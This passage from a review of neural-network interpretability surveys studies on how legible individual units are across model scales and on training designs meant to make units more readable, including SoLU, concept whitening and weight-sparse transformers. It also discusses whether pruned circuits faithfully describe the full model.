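- In set B, the word "for" appears in some other role, such as in a comment or as part of a name.
- Set C is ordinary Python code.

The program samples everything else, such as variable names, nesting and length, at the rates found in 253,398 Python files, and records each choice.

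Set C provides the unit. If a neuron's activation on ordinary code has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ at that kind of position, Wilam rescales each activation $x$ and subtracts the average for set B from the average for set A:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{profile} = \bar z_A - \bar z_B$$

Subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself. Suppose two neurons both average 5 on set A and 4 on set B, a difference of 1. If the first normally varies by 0.5, its profile value is 1/0.5 = 2, which is large. If the second normally varies by 10, its value is 1/10 = 0.1, which is negligible.

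To measure noise, Wilam generates the prompts twice, with the same basic loops in different surroundings, and compares the two profiles. The distance between two profiles is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If the two versions have a cosine of 0.98, their distance is 0.2, which becomes the unit of noise. If the profiles of two different concepts have a cosine of 0.5, their distance is 1, or five noise units.

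The method also includes nine checks. In one, Wilam shuffles the labels of sets A and B many times, and the real profile is worth interpreting only if it is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. In another, he changes how often features such as nesting occur. This moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, so researchers with different mixtures of prompts could get noticeably different results for the same neurons. Few other studies of neurons report anything comparable, and the shift is a good reason to distrust a list of "loop neurons" from a handful of handwritten prompts.

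Wilam tested the method on OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, with prompts of about 55 tokens. Python suits the method unusually well because its grammar lists every construct and a program can generate correct examples. Generating a fair set B for a concept such as morbidity would be much harder. Wilam didn't test how well the generated prompts represent real code. The noise unit covers only variation in what surrounds the loops, because both versions use the same basic loops. He estimates the variation between loops separately.

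### Are units in larger networks as legible?

One reason to expect clearer units in larger networks is that fewer features need to share a unit when there are more units. Another is that networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like a person's, so they might rely on features that people recognise.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the forced-choice test. They compared nine image networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The training sets ranged from about a million photographs to 400 million. They tested 767 randomly chosen units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and repeat participation.

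Larger networks had units that were no easier to interpret. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. No network's units were clearer than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret, and with synthetic images as references they tended to be harder.

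Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool it. Synthetic images generated from this network were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, probably because the robust network responds less to meaningless fine patterns. Photographs were still much more helpful than synthetic images for every network where they tested both.

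The 80% came from an easy version of the test, in which the new photographs were among those that activate the unit most and least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the test harder by choosing less extreme new photographs, starting around the 99th percentile of activations and the corresponding point at the low end. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images as references, and it also fell sharply with photographs as references. They didn't test synthetic images at the 95th and 85th percentiles, but accuracy with photographs fell further there. Units that were easy to understand in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

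An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so what people learn from the reference images seems to apply only to a tiny fraction of inputs. The activations tapered off smoothly with no separate group at the top, which suggests that units don't respond to one thing at their extremes and another in their normal range. If they did, the harder test would be unfair.

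In a later study, *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues report that its results correlate with people's, and that the differences between models come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, which the study links to superposition.

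### A test that people can pass with useless examples

In 2026, Colin and colleagues found a problem with using the forced-choice test to compare networks. They repeated the test for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating images.

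This undermines the original ranking, in which ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 gains about 27 points and ResNet-50 gains 23, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. Another way to adjust for a baseline is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32. By that measure the two networks are about equal, at a little under 60%. The safest conclusion is that the test can't rank networks this close together.

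Colin and colleagues then designed a test in which participants can't answer by ruling out a second photograph. Participants see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where the feature is active. They click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph. Clicking a spot with average activation scores 50, and clicking the most active spot scores 100. In a second task, participants describe the feature in words, and a language model measures how well different people's descriptions agree.

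They compared two ordinary classifiers with four foundation models, which are models trained on large general datasets for use in many tasks:

| Vision transformer | Training | Click score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
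| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the scores, as they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores in the table.

However, these are SAE features from each model's final layer, not units, so the result can't be compared directly with the earlier one. The features were also chosen for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, the task the two ordinary classifiers were trained on. Since five of the six models are about the same size, the differences reflect training rather than scale. The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features' activations were within an image. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, which might explain why it did better than DINOv2.

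### Neurons that recur across models

An average over random units can hide changes within the population. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) study what they call Rosetta neurons, which have close counterparts in independently trained models. They run the same inputs through two models and compute the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron.

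For language models, they used about 10 million tokens of text and four model families, with sizes from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For image models, the range was about 80 million to 5 billion. In both cases, the number of matches $R$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, these exponents imply that the number of recurring neurons grows by a factor of only 7 to 15, so their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its value in the smallest model. Untrained networks had very few matches and no trend with size, so having more candidate neurons doesn't explain the growth.

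The recurring neurons also became more selective. In the Pythia language models, their output weights increasingly favoured a small set of words, while the other neurons' weights stayed almost unselective. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images shared one visual feature. As models grew, it found a shared feature for more of the recurring neurons and fewer of the others. GPT-5.4 is a reasonable but imperfect judge. In a separate check, it predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

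Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of limited capacity. Rank the features of the data by how much each helps the network, and suppose that feature $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. Making a feature cleaner has diminishing returns, and the total amount of isolation is limited by the number of neurons:

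$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. That means $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is the same for all of them, which gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Features beyond the cutoff $r_0$ remain in superposition. For $\beta = 2$, here is what happens when the cutoff doubles from 10 to 20:

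| Feature's rank | Isolation, cutoff 10 | Isolation, cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a neuron recurs across models when its isolation is at least 3. Doubling the number of recurring neurons from 5 to 10 then requires about four times as many neurons in the network, because the total isolation rises about fourfold. The first five recurring neurons also become cleaner. In general, the number of recurring neurons grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is always slower than $N$.

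This explains the overall pattern but doesn't predict the measured exponents, because Dravid and colleagues assume that importance follows a power law instead of measuring $\beta$. DINOv3 is an exception to the pattern, with no clear trend in the number of recurring neurons, possibly because its training adds constraints on the intermediate layers.

They tested one recurring neuron in more detail, which responds to JavaScript in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used its activation to pick functions from a collection of code in several languages, up to the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They then trained GPT-2 further on the chosen code and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The F1 score combines the share of the chosen code that is JavaScript with the share of all the JavaScript that was chosen.

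| Code chosen by | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| A non-recurring neuron that responds to JavaScript | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| The recurring neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

A score of 0.98 is very high for a single neuron. Unlike the object detectors that Gale and colleagues tested, this neuron misses few examples and responds to few wrong ones. The non-recurring neuron also seemed to respond to JavaScript in its top examples, but it mostly responded to other code, which again shows that top examples can mislead. However, the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, chosen for its response to JavaScript, and programming languages are easier to tell apart than most concepts.

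### Can the average stay flat while some units get clearer?

The results of Dravid and colleagues needn't contradict those of Zimmermann and colleagues. Suppose that 20% of the units in a small network recur, and that people score 90% on those and 78% on the rest. In a larger network, only 10% recur, but people score 98% on those and still 78% on the rest. The average score falls slightly, from 80.4% to 80.0%, although the recurring units in the larger network are much clearer and probably more numerous.

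This could explain the flat averages, but neither group tested it directly. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't identify which of their units recur, and Dravid and colleagues relied on output weights and GPT-5.4 rather than on people. The networks in the two studies also hardly overlap in size. The largest in the first study had 89 million parameters, about the size of the smallest image model in the second.

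If the explanation is right, looking for units that recur becomes more useful as networks grow, and inspecting random units becomes less so. The search takes a lot of computation, though. Comparing two language models of about 30 billion parameters took eight high-end graphics processors about a day.

People have tested units only in image networks that are tiny by current standards. They have counted recurring neurons only in language models of up to about 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion. Unlike the assistants most people use, those language models had no further training after learning to predict text. We don't know whether the same trends continue in the largest commercial models, and outside researchers can't easily find out because companies rarely release the weights.

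## Can a network be designed so that its units are easier to read?

Ordinary training optimises only a network's answers, so nothing forces its units to have meanings that people can recognise. Some changes to training make units more or less legible as a side effect. For example, the ResNet-50 that withstood adversarial images gave more helpful synthetic pictures. Other networks are designed to be legible, which raises the questions of how much performance they lose and whether they really become simpler.

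### One object part per filter

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each filter in a classifier's upper layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal. An ordinary filter in those layers might respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. Their method adds a loss for each filter and needs no labels for parts.

The loss compares the filter's feature map, an $n \times n$ grid, with $n^2$ templates, one for each position $\mu$ where the part might be. The template's value at position $[i,j]$ is

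$$t_{ij} = \tau \max\!\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|[i,j]-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\right)$$

The distance $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts steps up, down and sideways, and $\tau$ is a positive constant. With $\beta = 4$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, and an 8×8 grid, the template is $\tau$ at the centre, $\tau/2$ one step away, 0 two steps away and $-\tau$ four or more steps away. A feature map fits it well if all its activity is near one point. Another template is $-\tau$ everywhere and fits a map with no activity.

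Training assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. The loss rewards mutual information between maps and templates, which pushes the filter towards a single active spot on images of that category and no activation on others. During the forward pass, the network also multiplies each map by the template centred on its peak and sets negative results to zero. In the 8×8 example, only the peak and its four direct neighbours can remain non-zero.

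Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three versions of VGG, and tested them on 37 animal categories. They measured how well each filter matched labelled body parts and how stable its location was. By these measures, the modified networks' filters were much more meaningful than ordinary ones. However, the measures are close to what the loss rewards, so good scores are mainly evidence that the training worked. Zhang and colleagues expected the design to lower accuracy slightly.

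The method also assumes that an image contains only one target object (*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, 2019). If there are two cats, a filter for heads can keep its response to only one of the heads. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because skip connections usually mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

### Axes for chosen concepts

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) choose the concepts in advance and collect example photographs of each. They then replace one of the network's normalisation layers with a module that works in two steps.

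The first step, whitening, subtracts the average activation and applies a matrix that removes correlations between axes and gives each axis a variance of 1. Without whitening, the activations may form a long, narrow cloud in which unrelated concepts lie in nearly the same direction.

The second step uses the fact that whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation. Chen and colleagues look for the rotation whose axes $q_1, \dots, q_k$ maximise

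$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{z \in Z_j} q_j \cdot \psi(z)$$

Here $Z_j$ holds the activations for the $n_j$ examples of concept $j$, $\psi$ is the whitening step, and the axes must be at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, suppose photographs of airplanes have an average activation of (0.6, 0.8) after whitening. The rotation could align that direction with the first axis, so the average becomes (1, 0).

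Chen and colleagues report that a pretrained network with this module matched the original network's accuracy within one more pass through the training data. This is plausible because a rotation by itself loses no information.

But the label on an axis can be misleading. In an early layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis to warm colours. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat this as a finding about what early layers can represent, but anyone who trusted the labels would misunderstand what these axes detect. Concepts that often occur together, such as beds and bedside lamps, may also be poorly represented by axes at right angles.

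### Softmax linear units

In language models the main obstacle is polysemantic neurons, and superposition may be the cause. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage both by changing the activation function. Many transformers use GELU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the softmax, taken over all the neurons in the layer:

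$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Each neuron's output now also depends on the totals of the other neurons it competes with. If four neurons have totals of (4, 1, 4, 1), their outputs are about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the two strong neurons reduce the outputs of the weak ones almost to zero.

The function also penalises features that are spread over several neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, two features of equal strength might give totals of (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The table shows the length of each list of numbers as it passes through the layer.

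| Feature | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4 | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| Spread over four neurons | 4 | 0.88 | 2.83 |

The last column matters because models that used SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the list's average from each number and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. With this addition, the models performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

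But LayerNorm also restores the spread-out feature to full strength. Researchers inspect the activations before LayerNorm, where the feature appears only as four values of 0.44.

To measure how easy the neurons were to interpret, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

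| Size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

For the largest model, the difference is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so part of the benefit may come from the normalisation.

SoLU helped in practice. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress interpreting the earliest MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they found, for example, separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, one neuron responded to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of random mixed-case strings, which supports the interpretation without relying on top examples.

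The ratings, however, cover only strong activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples from the whole activation range of a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, but the result is what we would expect if the LayerNorm restores hidden features. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, especially for designs that aim to make strong activations clean.

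### Eight active neurons at a time

A stricter rule keeps only the strongest activations, so that information can't be hidden in weak ones. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but the model keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

A language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

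| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same prediction error | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The second row is a good control because it shows that width alone explains little of the gain. The sparse model's drawback, shown in the first row, is that it needs eight times as many neurons to predict text equally well. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons.

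### Removing most of the weights

Even when few neurons are active, each can still read from every channel of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead limits each neuron's connections, in models trained on Python code.

After every training step, the program keeps the largest-magnitude weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps every weight at first, then steadily lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. A weight set to zero still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At most points in the network, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

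A neuron with only a few nonzero input weights can't use a concept that is spread over hundreds of channels, so training favours representing each concept in a few channels. Limiting the number of nonzero weights also gives individual channels of the residual stream a meaning they normally lack, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues measure legibility by how small a part of the model can do a task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The parts they can remove, called nodes, are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. Pruning gives each node an adjustable number that switches it on if positive, and minimises

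$$\text{task loss} + c \cdot (\text{number of nodes kept})$$

Nodes that are switched off are held at their average activation over the training data. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the program uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. Gao and colleagues then take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. They count the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights between its nodes.

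Compared with an ordinary model that predicts code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely:

1. A neuron in the first MLP writes to a channel that is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. This is the "quote detector".
2. A second neuron in the same MLP writes to another channel, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
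3. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value.
4. At the last token, the head's query is always the same positive number, so the head attends mainly to the token with the largest key, the opening mark.
5. The head copies that token's value to the last token. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+9) = 94\%$ of the attention. If the mark's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94.

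The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Another of the three circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted a failure outside the examples used to find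 the circuit, which is good evidence for it.

### Sparsity, size and cost

In a model of fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each has half as many connections on average, but those connections can be arranged in more ways. Gao and colleagues have not managed to sustain these improvements beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

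The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and that using the method to explain a frontier model completely would be infeasible. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation "terrible" and says he accepts the downside of having to train special models in order to get clean circuits.

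They propose instead to build legible models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and look for the same mechanisms in larger models, or to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow subject such as deception. They tried the second approach on a small scale, using trained "bridges" to translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change into a four-layer ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar intervention for another task had a weaker effect.

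### Do the circuits describe the original model?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then asked whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when Rita went home", the model had to continue with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. Nodes also changed roles; for example, one was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original.

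In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful runs produced circuits that used this shortcut and failed on sentences with two names of the same gender. The original model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it can't have relied on the shortcut.

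These results are a serious problem for circuit size as a measure, because pruning can partly create a circuit instead of finding one. They are less of a problem for the bracket explanation, which Gao and colleagues tested on the unpruned model. Drori also set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, though he suspects that setting them to their averages might have been more faithful. He attributes the results to the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

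Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short program that tries to identify those places from the text. To test the program, they restore the weight only where it says the weight matters:

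$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the original model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored in the chosen places. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, recovery is 0.8. A weight passes if restoring it in the chosen places gives a recovery of at least 0.75 and restoring it everywhere else instead gives at most 0.25, averaged over new texts, with some allowance for noise.

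| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because those models share an architecture and training data. Sparse training made a nonzero weight about six times as likely to have a simple description. Still, about 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights failed the test.

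### Has the computation moved out of sight?

If mixed features help a network predict, training will tend to preserve them in any part of the network that a constraint doesn't cover. SoLU is the clearest example, because performance fell when the activation function suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm restored them. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood everything.

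The other designs also leave room for units that are hard to read. Zhang and colleagues constrain only the uppermost convolutional layers, so the layers below can stay as mixed as before. Concept whitening removes correlations between axes, but information about airplanes can still be present in axes assigned to other concepts. Korznikov and colleagues limit the MLP neurons and leave attention unconstrained. Weight sparsity covers almost the whole model, yet Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several nodes. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are. In the bracket circuit, one node has different activity levels for no list, a flat list and a nested list.

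If sharing units lets a network represent more features, a design that prevents sharing should make the network perform worse or need more computing time. The size of that penalty gives a rough idea of how much the design has changed the network. The penalty was substantial for SoLU without LayerNorm, the eight-neuron limit and weight sparsity. It was almost zero for concept whitening and SoLU with LayerNorm, which both leave the network plenty of room to mix features. But the penalty is weak evidence by itself, since weight-sparse models need more computing time partly because of the chips they run on.

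A better test is to look for the missing computation directly. Leavitt and Morcos, for example, penalised class selectivity and then checked whether it had moved into combinations of units. Similarly, one can examine weak activations in a SoLU model, or compare a pruned circuit with the full model on new kinds of input.

Another risk of coupling a legible model to an ordinary one is that the two could produce the same output in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the replacement model turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. Gao and colleagues' bridges match the two models before every attention block and MLP, which should make such shortcuts harder, but they made only two interventions, too few to rule the shortcuts out.
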